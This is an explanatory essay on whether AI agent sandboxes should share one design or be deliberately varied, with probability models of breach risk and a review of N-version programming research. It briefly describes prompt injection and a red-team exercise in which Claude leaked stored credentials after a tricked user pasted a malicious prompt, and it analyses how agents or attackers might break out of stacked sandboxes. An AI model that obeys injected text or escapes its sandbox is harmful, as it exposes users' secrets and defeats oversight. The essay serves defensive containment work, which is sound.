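# Should AI Agent Sandboxes Be Standardized or Deliberately Diversified?

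## What agent sandboxes are, and how they can be alike or different

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or using a network. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program inside it can reach. A breakout occurs when the program reaches something the sandbox was meant to block. As more companies let agents run code, they must decide how similar their sandboxes should be. If most agents share one well-defended design, defenders can pool their effort, but one flaw exposes all of those agents. Using different designs reduces the number of agents that one flaw can affect, but it splits the effort and makes it more likely that some sandbox will fail. An older version of this argument in computer security concerns monocultures, which are populations of computers that run the same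 software and so share its flaws.

Sandboxes can't be compared by product name alone, because products with different names often run on the same underlying parts, and a single product can use several quite different isolation methods.

### Why agents need one

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The agent runtime, which is ordinary software, sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

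Nobody can review an agent's actions in advance, because the model chooses each one at run time. Tool output enters the same conversation as the user's instructions, so a sentence in a web page or log file can change what the agent does next (prompt injection). An agent running on someone's own machine may also be able to use that person's files, account credentials and access keys.

One safeguard is to ask the user to approve each step. Anthropic tried this with its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and paid less attention the more they saw. Training the model to resist bad instructions helps, but also leaves gaps. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from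 the agent's own user, so nothing about it looked suspicious.

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever causes the agent to act badly. In *SideKernel*, a paper about a sandbox he built for Macs, Prasakis (2026) therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary, whether an attacker or a hallucination caused it to misbehave.

### Where the boundary lies

Programs access files, network connections and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls the hardware and enforces separation between programs. Isolation methods differ mainly in which software handles the agent's system calls. That determines the attack surface (all the code and interfaces that an untrusted program can reach and might exploit) and the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation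 to hold).

The lightest method runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host machine's kernel, which checks them against a policy. macOS has Seatbelt for this, while Linux has Landlock and seccomp, plus bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for customers, describes a runtime of this kind that restricts reading and writing to configured paths and sends network traffic through a proxy that passes only allowed domains. The boundary is a set of checks inside the host's kernel, so users have to trust that entire kernel, the policy, and the proxy. Very low overhead and easy setup probably explain much of the method's popularity.

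A container goes further by having its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, which Linux provides. The host's files are hidden from programs inside unless somebody mounts them. System calls still go straight to the host's kernel, though, so one vulnerability there can be enough for a breakout. Users also have to trust the container software and, above all, the settings. The guide rates the strength of container isolation as "setup dependent", and its example of a hardened container has over a dozen options.

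gVisor, which came out of Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that catches the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so that few reach the real kernel. An attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor first, and then has only a narrow part of the host's kernel to work on. The price depends on the workload. Anthropic puts it at about nothing for pure computation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and as much as 10 to 200 times for programs that open and close files constantly.

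A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few emulated devices. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest kernel apart from the host, and a small program on the host emulates the devices the guest needs. Amazon's Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Kata Containers, an open-source project, wraps containers in similar lightweight virtual machines. An agent can take over the guest kernel completely and still be inside the sandbox. Containment depends on the processor, the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines) and the device emulation. The guide gives gVisor and virtual machines the same grade, "excellent" with correct setup, because a virtual machine is only as good as its hypervisor and device code.

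Language runtimes don't fit neatly on this scale. WebAssembly, for example, is a format for compiled code that can't make system calls directly and can only call the functions its runtime provides. The boundary is therefore inside an ordinary process on the host, and its security depends on the runtime's compiler and those functions. An attacker who exploits a flaw in either can make system calls to the host's kernel with that process's rights. Such a runtime is too limited for an agent that needs to install and run arbitrary Linux programs.

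Prasakis lists 22 sandboxes for agents. Twelve give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's, two rely on a language runtime, and one (Daytona) offers both containers and microVMs. He compiled the list to find competitors to his own microVM product, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each design is. He judges that designs with a shared kernel or a language runtime dominate the market, and he puts the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Grok Build in that group.

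### Standard interface, standard requirements, standard code

A "standard agent sandbox" could mean a standard interface, standard security requirements or a standard implementation. A standard interface specifies the commands that software uses to create a sandbox, run something in it and delete it. Standard security requirements specify what every sandbox must achieve but leave the method open. A standard implementation means that everyone runs the same code, and it is the only one of the three that creates a monoculture in the strict sense.

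*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) is a security design for Kubernetes, the open-source system that runs containers across many machines. It requires agent-generated code to run in short-lived sandboxes with kernel-level isolation and no standing credentials. gVisor and Kata Containers can both meet this requirement, although they isolate programs in very different ways. But if the requirement's writers overlooked a way out of the sandbox, every sandbox that conforms may leave it open, even if their code differs.

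Most of the visible convergence in 2026 is in interfaces. One example is OpenSandbox, an open-source project. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) announced in October that OpenSandbox had joined the foundation, and described the project's two interfaces. Through the lifecycle interface, an agent can create, pause, resume, copy and delete a sandbox. Through the execution interface, it runs commands and handles files. A server translates these requests for the underlying system, currently either Docker (a widely used container system) or Kubernetes, so the agent's code stays the same on both. Previously, according to the foundation, each provider had its own interface, so an agent built for one provider became tied to it.

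The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project has a similar aim within Kubernetes. Its maintainers explain that Kubernetes' existing building blocks suit large numbers of interchangeable, short-lived programs, while an agent needs one persistent workspace that sits idle most of the time and wakes quickly (Kubernetes, 2026). New containers take about a second to start, so the project can keep a pool of ready sandboxes. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation describes the project as an orchestrator that delegates isolation to runtimes such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The Kata project added support for Agent Sandbox at its launch in November 2025 (Kaiser, 2025, *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*), and Google made Agent Sandbox generally available on its Kubernetes service in May 2026 (Royal and Hockin, 2026, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*).

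These interfaces make it easier to use a variety of sandbox implementations. If switching from gVisor to Kata Containers means changing one setting, an operator can run half its agents on each without writing everything twice. Anyone who wants diverse implementations therefore has a good reason to support common interfaces.

In practice, though, a common interface tends to bring common code and common defaults. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source runtime for agents, is an example. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* lists four backends: Docker, Podman (another container system), microVMs and Kubernetes. The user's commands are the same for all four, but the management server accepts only one backend at a time and selects the microVM only if the operator specifies it by name. OpenSandbox likewise runs agents on the host's kernel by default, as Prasakis notes.

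OpenShell also runs the same supervisor program in every sandbox. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the supervisor as the local security boundary. It starts the agent with reduced privileges, applies the file policy, routes network traffic through a checking proxy and handles credentials. If an operator runs OpenShell on Docker in one office and on microVMs in another, a bug in how the host's kernel handles system calls mainly endangers the Docker office, while a bug in the supervisor's network rules can let data out of both.

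It is hard to say how many organizations will end up using OpenShell. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that Canonical and Red Hat, which both sell versions of Linux, were integrating it, and that Microsoft was collaborating on a version for Windows. On 1 December NVIDIA named IBM, Palantir, Databricks and ServiceNow among the companies that had adopted it, though "adopted" in a press release can mean anything from a trial to use for every agent in the company. The industry has also not settled on one interface. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, also hosts OpenKruise Agents, another system for managing agent sandboxes. *OpenKruise Agents v0.6.0* (CNCF, 2026) announced that system's latest release in November. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that in the same week the foundation took in gVisor and another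 Google project, Agent Substrate, which is for running agents.

### Different names, same parts

Sandboxes from two different companies may differ less than a buyer would expect from their names. The table below combines what Prasakis, Anthropic and NVIDIA disclose about their own and other products. The entry for OpenShell and Landlock comes from NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026), which is a marketing page but is specific on this point.

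| Shared part | Products that rely on it |
| --- | --- |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Claude Code, nono, Fence, Agent Safehouse |
| Landlock (Linux) | OpenShell, nono, Landrun |
| Firecracker | E2B, Vercel Sandbox, Amazon's Lambda and Fargate |
| Apple's Virtualization framework | Claude Cowork on macOS, SideKernel |
| Guest kernel from Kata Containers | Kata Containers, SideKernel |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox controller | Google's Kubernetes service, OpenShell on Kubernetes |

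Sandboxes can share more than the table shows. Firecracker and libkrun, the library behind OpenShell's microVMs, are separate programs, but on Linux both depend on KVM, the virtualization component of the Linux kernel. A flaw in KVM could therefore affect both E2B and OpenShell. Shared configuration is even harder to spot because lists of components don't include it. If two teams copy the same sample settings for a container, they also copy any mistake in them, and they may never learn that they have this in common.

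A flaw in a component that two sandboxes share doesn't always let an agent escape both. SideKernel and Kata Containers share a guest kernel, but that kernel runs inside the sandbox, so an agent that breaks it still has to escape the virtual machine. A flaw in Apple's framework would be much worse for SideKernel, because the framework is the sandbox's boundary.

### Spreading agents out, or stacking barriers

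"Diversity" also covers two separate policies. Fleet diversity means running different agents in different sandbox designs, so that one flaw affects only some of them. If a company runs 500 agents in gVisor and 500 in Firecracker, an attacker who finds a way out of gVisor can free the first 500 but needs a separate way out of Firecracker to free the rest. Layered diversity means putting one agent behind several barriers of different design, so that it can break out only if all of them fail. The same company could run all 1,000 agents in gVisor inside a virtual machine, and a way out of gVisor alone would then free none of them. But that fleet is uniform, so an attacker who gets through both barriers can free all 1,000. The next section covers the probabilities.

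Most engineering advice about agents favours layers of protection. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform combines OpenShell, which runs on the server's main processor, with a monitor named Sentry on a separate networking processor. According to NVIDIA (2026), the networking processor sits on the machine's only path to the model, so if an agent defeats OpenShell, hardware it does not control still monitors its traffic to the model. More than 100 organizations back the platform, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026). Running the two barriers on different hardware gives some protection, but both come from one company, and if an operator gives them the same mistaken policy, both will allow whatever it wrongly permits.

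Podala Narasimha proposes seven layers of defence, including identity, authorization, a gVisor or Kata sandbox, and network rules. The design assumes that the Kubernetes control system, the machine's kernel, the policy engines and the identity provider all work, so fewer than seven independent failures could defeat it. He reports no measurements of how often attacks succeed against it. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (writing as akingscote, 2026) also prefers nested defences, with gVisor inside a set of Kubernetes controls. He adds that an off-the-shelf product may be enough for an ordinary coding agent, while tests of an AI model's hacking skills need a whole purpose-built system.

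### Variety that nobody planned

As Kingscote's remark suggests, sandboxes today differ most often because users need different things. Anthropic has three main agent products, each with its own sandbox design. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session. The risk there is that one customer's agent could reach another customer or Anthropic's own systems. Claude Code has to work with the files and tools on a developer's machine to be of much use. Developers can judge shell commands, so Anthropic began with approval requests and later added Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which cut the requests by 84%.

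Claude Cowork is for general office work, and its users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside it, and any failure at startup left the product unusable. So Anthropic moved the agent's control loop to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine.

A flaw in gVisor would not affect Claude Code or Cowork, so Anthropic gets some of the benefit of fleet diversity as a by-product. The benefit is uneven because the sandboxes vary by product and operating system, and all Cowork users on a Mac depend on the same Apple framework.

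The lesson Anthropic draws from these products favours shared components. Hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up, while its own additions failed, including a custom proxy that let data leave through an approved destination. This evidence deserves some weight because few companies publish their failures in such detail. But it comes from one company and covers only the problems that someone found. The custom parts were also the newest, and new code tends to have more undiscovered bugs whether or not anyone else uses it.

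### How many people use a sandbox at all

Before building his own sandbox, Prasakis ran a survey with 80 respondents, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Among these agent users, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Of those who had never used one, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Current and former sandbox users complained most about getting networking to work, setting up their tools again, and moving files in and out.

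The survey was informal, as he says, and its respondents came from his professional network, a Zurich startup community and his university. A third of them worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary users. However, some people use a sandbox without knowing it. Code that an agent executes on claude.ai runs in a gVisor container, but the user might well answer "never" when asked about using a sandbox.

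If the true figure is close to this, many developers' agents have no sandbox to standardize or diversify. A single product that is easy to install would probably help these developers more than any policy about variety, even if it gave them all the same flaw, because they now have no barrier at all.

### Who chooses, and against which harm

A developer with one agent on one laptop can't have fleet diversity, so she can only pick a sandbox and decide whether to add a second barrier. A large operator, such as a cloud company or an AI laboratory with thousands of agents, can divide them among several designs but must pay to maintain each one. Industry bodies mostly standardize interfaces. A government can write requirements, or favour one implementation by buying it. If every developer sensibly picks the sandbox with the best record, the result is an unintended monoculture that no single developer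 can do much about.

A comparison of sandboxes should also specify which harm they are meant to prevent. Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. One protects the host from harm by the agent, such as malware or deleted files. The other controls network access, to keep data in the sandbox from leaking and to protect outsiders from attacks by the agent. A product can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other. Prasakis's own SideKernel isolates the agent from the host with a microVM, but its network control is little more than an on/off switch, whereas Docker's product lets the user allow or block individual destinations. An operator who mixes three kinds of kernel isolation and sends all traffic through one proxy has diversified its protection against damage to its machines, but has done almost nothing about leaks.

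The value of using different sandbox designs also depends on which failures matter most. A cloud company may fear most that hundreds of customers lose data on the same day, and splitting its fleet between designs directly addresses that risk. A laboratory that tests a dangerous model may regard even one breakout as a disaster. For that laboratory, running a second design alongside the first adds another way for a breakout to happen, while putting a second barrier around every agent means that both barriers must fail before an agent escapes.

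## What probability theory says about shared and different sandboxes

The cloud company and the laboratory would make opposite choices, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an operator splits its agents equally among k sandbox designs. Each design has a probability p of having a usable flaw in a given year, meaning one that somebody finds and exploits before the operator fixes it. If a design has such a flaw, all the agents using that design count as breached. Assume for now that the designs are independent, so a flaw in one doesn't change the probability of a flaw in another.

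The expected share of agents breached is then p, however many designs there are. Each of the k designs runs 1/k of the agents and fails with probability p, so it adds p/k to the average. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because no breach happens only if all k designs survive the year. This chance rises with every design the operator adds. The chance of losing every agent is pᵏ, because all k designs have to fail in the same year, and it falls exponentially as k grows.

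If variety did not weaken the individual designs, it would leave the average loss unchanged and replace rare total losses with more frequent partial ones. But people who review, test and repair four designs usually have less time for each. Suppose that p is 0.04 if a fixed amount of defensive effort all goes into one design, and 0.10 for each design if the same effort is split among four. These values are illustrative, not measurements of real sandboxes. The last column of the table shows the hypothetical case in which each of the four designs gets the full effort.

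| Outcome in one year | One design, p = 0.04 | Four designs, p = 0.10 each | Four designs, p = 0.04 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of any breach | 4% | 34.4% | 15.1% |
| Expected share of agents breached | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of losing every agent | 4% | 0.01% | 0.0003% |
| Expected squared share | 0.04 | 0.0325 | 0.0112 |

The last row gives large breaches extra weight by squaring the fraction of the fleet lost, so losing a quarter counts as one sixteenth and losing all of it counts as one. The formula is p² + p(1 − p)/k. The first term depends only on how good the designs are, and the second shrinks as the operator adds designs.

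### How harm grows with the number of agents breached

The first row is the relevant one for an operator that wants to avoid even one breach, and there the four-design fleet is more than eight times as likely to fail. To match the single design, each of the four would need a p of about 0.01, a quarter of the single design's, with only a quarter of the effort. If the annual risk stays the same, the single design has about a one-in-three chance of a breach within ten years, while the four-design fleet is almost certain to have one (98.5%).

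The laboratory with the dangerous model is in this position, and ordinary operators can get into it without noticing. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. The service survives as long as one server works. But if an attacker can subvert the whole set by corrupting a single server, having 13 gives the attacker 13 places to try. A fleet of agents has the same weakness if every sandbox holds a credential for one central database.

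When each breached agent does about the same damage, for instance by exposing one customer's files, the expected share is the right measure for comparing the designs, and the single design wins by 4% to 10%. It would also win with other values, as long as concentrating the effort lowers p at all.

The case for splitting the fleet therefore depends on harm that grows faster than the number of agents breached. Harm may grow this way because repair capacity is limited. Suppose a team can restore 100 agents a day. If 250 agents are breached, the average agent waits a little over a day and the company loses about 310 agent-days of work. If all 1,000 are breached, the average wait is about five days and the loss is about 5,000 agent-days. The loss is sixteen times as large for four times as many breached agents, because it grows in proportion to the square of the share of the fleet breached.

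*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, a working paper on company networks, makes a similar argument. In insurance and investment, spreading risk normally appeals only to people who dislike risk, because the expected loss stays the same. In the paper's model, however, machines that fail together take longer to repair, which increases downtime. Diverse software therefore lowers the expected loss, so even a firm that is indifferent to risk should want some diversity.

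In the example, though, the four designs do only slightly better than the single design on the squared share. If splitting the effort left each design with a breach probability of 0.12 instead of 0.10, their figure would be 0.0408 and the single design would do better. The result also depends on how fast harm grows with the breached share. If harm is proportional to that share raised to some power, the four designs do better only when the power is above about 1.8.

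Four designs also protect against large losses less than one might expect. The chance that at least half the fleet is breached in a year is 5.2% with four designs, against 4% with one, because two failures out of four are not especially rare. With four designs, the chance of losing three quarters or more is only 0.37%. A company that could run its service on a quarter of its agents would therefore benefit a lot from the split, but one that needs more than half of them would do slightly better with the single design.

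### What it costs to split the effort

These results all depend on how much extra effort lowers p. If four times the effort lowered a design's p only from 0.10 to 0.08, the single design's squared share would be 0.08, much worse than the split fleet's 0.0325. If it lowered p to 0.03, the single design would be better on that measure too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why testing tends to have diminishing returns. It usually finds the most frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data from large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults were so rare that each would show up about once in 5,000 years of use. This evidence is weaker for security than for ordinary reliability, because someone reading the code may easily find a fault that users would meet only once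 in 5,000 years.

The downside of diversifying also depends on who does it. If the whole industry moves from one sandbox to four, the world's reviewers and testers have to divide their time among them. A single company that moves half its agents from gVisor to Firecracker takes nothing away from either project, because other people maintain both. Its case is closer to the last column of the table, where variety leaves the expected share unchanged and cuts the squared share by almost three quarters. It does have to divide its own work on settings, updates and monitoring. For a company with a small security team, that work may be the scarcer resource, and two good sandboxes configured badly could easily be worse than one good setup.

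### Two barriers around every agent

With layered diversity, an agent breaks out only if both barriers fail. If the barriers are independent and each has p = 0.10, both fail with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. Every agent sits behind the same pair, so the chance of any breach, the expected share of agents breached and the chance of losing the whole fleet are all 1%. This is lower than the hardened single design's figure on every row of the table, even though each barrier is much weaker than that design.

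Real barriers are rarely independent. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because of one shared component, mistake or assumption. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of software in digital control systems, separates the shared cause from the "coupling mechanism" through which it makes several components fail. If two teams copy the same faulty sample settings, the error in the settings is the shared cause and the copying is the coupling mechanism.

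Engineers often summarize this with one number. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* divides a component's failure rate into a fraction that comes from common causes and a remainder that is the component's own. Call the common fraction b. For two barriers at 0.10 each, a shared cause defeats both with probability 0.1b. Each barrier also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.1(1 − b), and both do so with the square of that. The chance of a breakout is therefore about

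0.1b + (0.1(1 − b))²

With b = 0.2 this comes to 2.6%, so a modest overlap more than doubles the risk. Most of that is the first term, which more barriers with the same shared cause can't reduce. A third barrier would lower the risk to 2.05%, and no number of them would lower it below 2%. At that point, an operator would do better to find out what the barriers have in common than to add another.

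When b is above about 0.36, the two barriers are worse than the single hardened design at 4%. That threshold is probably too low, because it uses p = 0.10, the value for a design that gets a quarter of the effort, while each of two barriers would get half. If half the effort gives p = 0.07, layering is better until b reaches about 0.56.

Shared causes do even more damage to the argument for splitting a fleet. If the four designs at 0.10 again have b = 0.2, and the shared cause opens all four at once, the chance of losing every agent rises from 0.01% to about 2%. The single design's chance is 4%, so the split's advantage falls from a factor of 400 to a factor of about 2. The expected squared share rises to about 0.044, which is worse than the single design's 0.04. In this example, a common fraction of 0.13 is enough to cancel the split's benefit on that measure.

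An operator estimating b therefore has to count shared parts, such as OpenShell's supervisor and Linux's KVM, even if the products have different names. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security*, a paper on distributing software across a network, likewise drops the assumption that different products have separate vulnerabilities.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

We can't assume that two sandboxes fail independently, even if they share no code, configuration or staff. Research on N-version programming shows why. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, and a system runs the programs together and takes the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what happens if the teams work completely independently but some inputs are harder to handle than others.

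Their model uses a difficulty function, θ(x). Of all the programs that teams might write for the task, θ(x) is the proportion that fail on input x. For a sandbox, an input could be any request from the program inside, and a failure would be allowing something that the sandbox should deny. Nearly every team handles simple requests correctly, but many make mistakes on requests that involve complicated rules and rare special cases.

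For one particular input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult, so programs written by independent teams fail together more often than this.

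Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose difficulty is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of inputs. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is 100 times as high. This is because the first program fails only on hard inputs, and the second has a 50% chance of failing on those too.

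Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give a small example with a more varied pattern, in which four possible programs face five possible inputs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time; if their failures were independent, the figure would be about 0.003%. The second program still helps, but it removes about a third of the failures instead of more than 99%.

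Programs that rarely fail can still fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee stress that this depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. If difficulty were 0.005 on every input, single programs would fail exactly as often as in the first example, but joint failures would match the independent figure. In one of their hypothetical cases, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the majority vote must be wrong less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but the uneven difficulty in this case raises the number to seventeen.

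Some results in this literature don't apply to sandboxes because they assume majority voting. Under majority voting, adding programs can make the result worse, because most programs give the same wrong answer on the hardest inputs. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven programs do better than any larger number. A stack of barriers prevents a breakout if any one of them holds, so within the model an extra barrier can't make a breakout more likely.

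Independence is a tempting assumption partly because measuring joint failures directly takes so much testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. If two programs that each pass this test were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands. Showing that directly would take about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure. Under the model, an operator can't simply multiply the two failure rates, and has to examine the pair together before counting them as two barriers. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, described in the next section, found the same kind of dependence in real programs.

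### Using different methods on purpose

The model makes the pessimistic assumption that both teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, such as different languages, algorithms or ways of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the chance of joint failure becomes

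E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures how much the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. In the earlier example, the hard 1% of inputs could differ between methods. If both methods have the same hard inputs, joint failure stays at 0.25%. If half of the hard inputs overlap, it drops to 0.125%. If none overlap, the programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

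This is a reason to consider how two sandboxes work as well as who wrote them. Developers of two gVisor-like products would probably struggle with the same system calls, while developers of a microVM, which leaves those calls to a guest kernel, face different hard problems. Pairing gVisor with a microVM should therefore give a lower covariance than pairing two gVisor-like products, though the model doesn't determine how much lower.

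Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, however, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. It does occur between individual faults. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes pairs of faults in which one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two could never be wrong together. This was luck, and the researchers discovered it only by testing the programs.

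How often each program fails also matters, not just how different the programs are. Suppose method A gives the difficulty pattern from before, 0.5 on 1% of inputs. Two programs written with A fail together on 0.25% of inputs. Now replace one of them with a program from a poor method B that fails on 60% of all inputs, hard or easy. Its failures are uncorrelated with A's, but the two programs fail together on 0.3% of inputs, which is slightly worse. An operator can't just choose the two best sandboxes either, because two slightly weaker ones may fail together less often.

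All these figures are averages over programs that teams might have written, but an operator has one particular pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that the average may understate the benefit. In their hypothetical case, a second version only halves the average failure rate, but it cuts the failure rate that an assessor could certify with 99% confidence to a tenth. That would happen if good programs tend to share their few remaining faults while bad programs each have extra faults of their own. The second version then helps most when the first is unusually bad. For an operator who can't tell whether its preferred sandbox is one of the bad ones, this may be a better reason to add a second barrier than the improvement in the average.

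They also acknowledge a limit to the argument. For two barriers built to a given standard, two different versions are always at least as good as two copies of the same version. But the theory doesn't show whether two ordinary versions are better than one version built to a higher standard, which is a separate question about cost. Bishop makes the same point about N-version programming, since the money for the additional versions could instead be spent on improving a single program.

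### What an adversary changes

The models above come from research on accidents, where inputs arrive by chance, whereas an attacker chooses them. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies, though some security specialists conclude that it doesn't, because the attacker's intentions don't remove the uncertainty. The attacker doesn't know exactly where the system is weak, and the owner doesn't know who will attack, when or how. The first successful use of each new flaw therefore still looks random to the owner. The probabilities often have to be judgements, because there are no long records of repeated trials, but a model can still be used to show that one design beats another over a wide range of values. This seems right, and the illustrative numbers here should be read in the same way.

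An attacker's choice of inputs changes the failure probabilities, sometimes by a lot. Suppose difficulty is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A random input then defeats both programs 0.25% of the time. An attacker who knows which inputs are hard will try only those, and will defeat both programs 25% of the time. If the first attempt fails, he can try another. A low failure rate on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of security. It is more useful to know whether a usable flaw exists and how much work it takes to find, which is why p in the worked example is a chance per year, not per input.

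In the two difficulty models, a joint failure occurs only if both programs fail on the same input. But an attacker facing stacked barriers can get through the first with one input and then send a different one to the second. Two sandboxes with no hard inputs in common would never fail together in the simple model, but an attacker could still defeat them one after the other. The negative covariance that makes different methods attractive in theory therefore doesn't directly apply to gVisor inside a microVM.

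The equation is still useful when x stands for a whole attack and its circumstances, as Littlewood and Strigini use it, rather than one input. x can then include the attacker's skill, which is a shared cause of failure even if the barriers are engineered separately. Suppose one attacker in ten is highly skilled and defeats each barrier with probability 0.55, while the others do so with probability 0.05. Averaged over all attackers, each barrier fails 10% of the time, as before. But both fail about 3.3% of the time, even if they have nothing technical in common, compared with 1% if all attackers were equally skilled.

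Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to reduce such dependence:

- "Separation" keeps the barriers away from shared causes, for example by having different teams build them.
- "Forced diversity" requires the teams to use different methods.
- "Tailored diversity" makes each barrier especially strong against the attacks that are most likely to get through the others.

They find little tailoring in the security proposals of their time, most of which simply hoped that different systems would have different flaws.

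A small example shows what tailoring can add. Suppose half of all attacks target kernel code and half exploit configuration mistakes. Barrier A lets through 20% of the kernel attacks and 2% of the configuration attacks. Suppose also that barriers A and B fail independently within each type of attack. If B has the same failure rates as A, both fail against 4% of kernel attacks and 0.04% of configuration attacks, or about 2% overall. If B's rates are reversed, both fail against 0.4% of each type.

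Every barrier in this example lets through 11% of the mixed attacks, so a test that reported only the average would show no difference between them. The attacker also controls the mix. He can double his success against the first pair from 2% to 4% by switching entirely to kernel attacks, but he gains nothing by switching against the second. Littlewood and Strigini ask for results by type of attack for this reason. Their example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch for hostile activity, but the recommendation also applies to sandboxes, because an operator choosing a second barrier needs to know which attacks get past the first.

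A flaw in a sandbox that protects a million agents is worth more to attackers than a flaw in one that protects a thousand, so a widely used design attracts more work from attackers as well as from defenders. In the worked example, this could raise the single design's p above 0.04. If p rose to 0.08, the single design would still have the lower expected share, 8% against 10%, but it would do clearly worse on the squared share. If the extra attacks cancelled the whole benefit of the extra defence, p would be 0.10 in both cases, the expected shares would be equal, and the single design's only remaining advantage would be fewer separate incidents.

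Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, model a company that can run two kinds of software. Each is attacked at a rate that depends on its market share, and some attacks work on both. Failures become more correlated as the proportion of shared vulnerabilities rises. If the two kinds of software attract attacks at similar rates, a mixture has second-order stochastic dominance over either one alone, which means that every company that dislikes risk should prefer the mixture.

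The condition about similar rates matters because, with unequal rates, the average loss is lowest if the company runs everything on the software that attracts fewer attacks. With equal rates, the paper's formula for expected failures doesn't depend on how the company divides its machines, so the mixture makes losses more even without reducing the average. Suppose the less popular product attracts a quarter as many attacks, and the two have no vulnerabilities in common. An even split then has 2.5 times the expected failures of putting every machine on the less popular product. That advantage lasts only while the product stays unpopular, and the model leaves out that an obscure product may have more undiscovered flaws because fewer people have examined it.

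A company with 1,000 agents is also too small to change these rates by itself. If it spreads them over four popular sandboxes, each of the four will be as attractive to attackers as before. Only a large shift across the industry, or a decision by one of the biggest operators, would make the most popular sandbox a less valuable target.

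## Experiments with independently written programs

The difficulty models predict that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but they don't predict how much more often. If the excess is small, an operator can closely estimate how often two barriers will fail together by multiplying their failure rates. Researchers have measured the excess since the late 1970s by having many people write the same program and counting how often their versions fail on the same input.

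### The claim behind N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and his colleagues developed N-version programming from 1977 onwards. They took the idea from hardware, where a vote among three identical chips nearly always gives the right answer because the chips wear out at different times. Copies of one program all contain the same faults, so voting among them doesn't help. Avizienis therefore wanted separately written programs, in the hope that their faults would differ.

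He called this hope the "fundamental conjecture" of the method, and much of the method's benefit depends on it. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, a majority vote is wrong on only about three inputs in a million. He even suggested that a project might save money by combining versions that nobody had fully tested.

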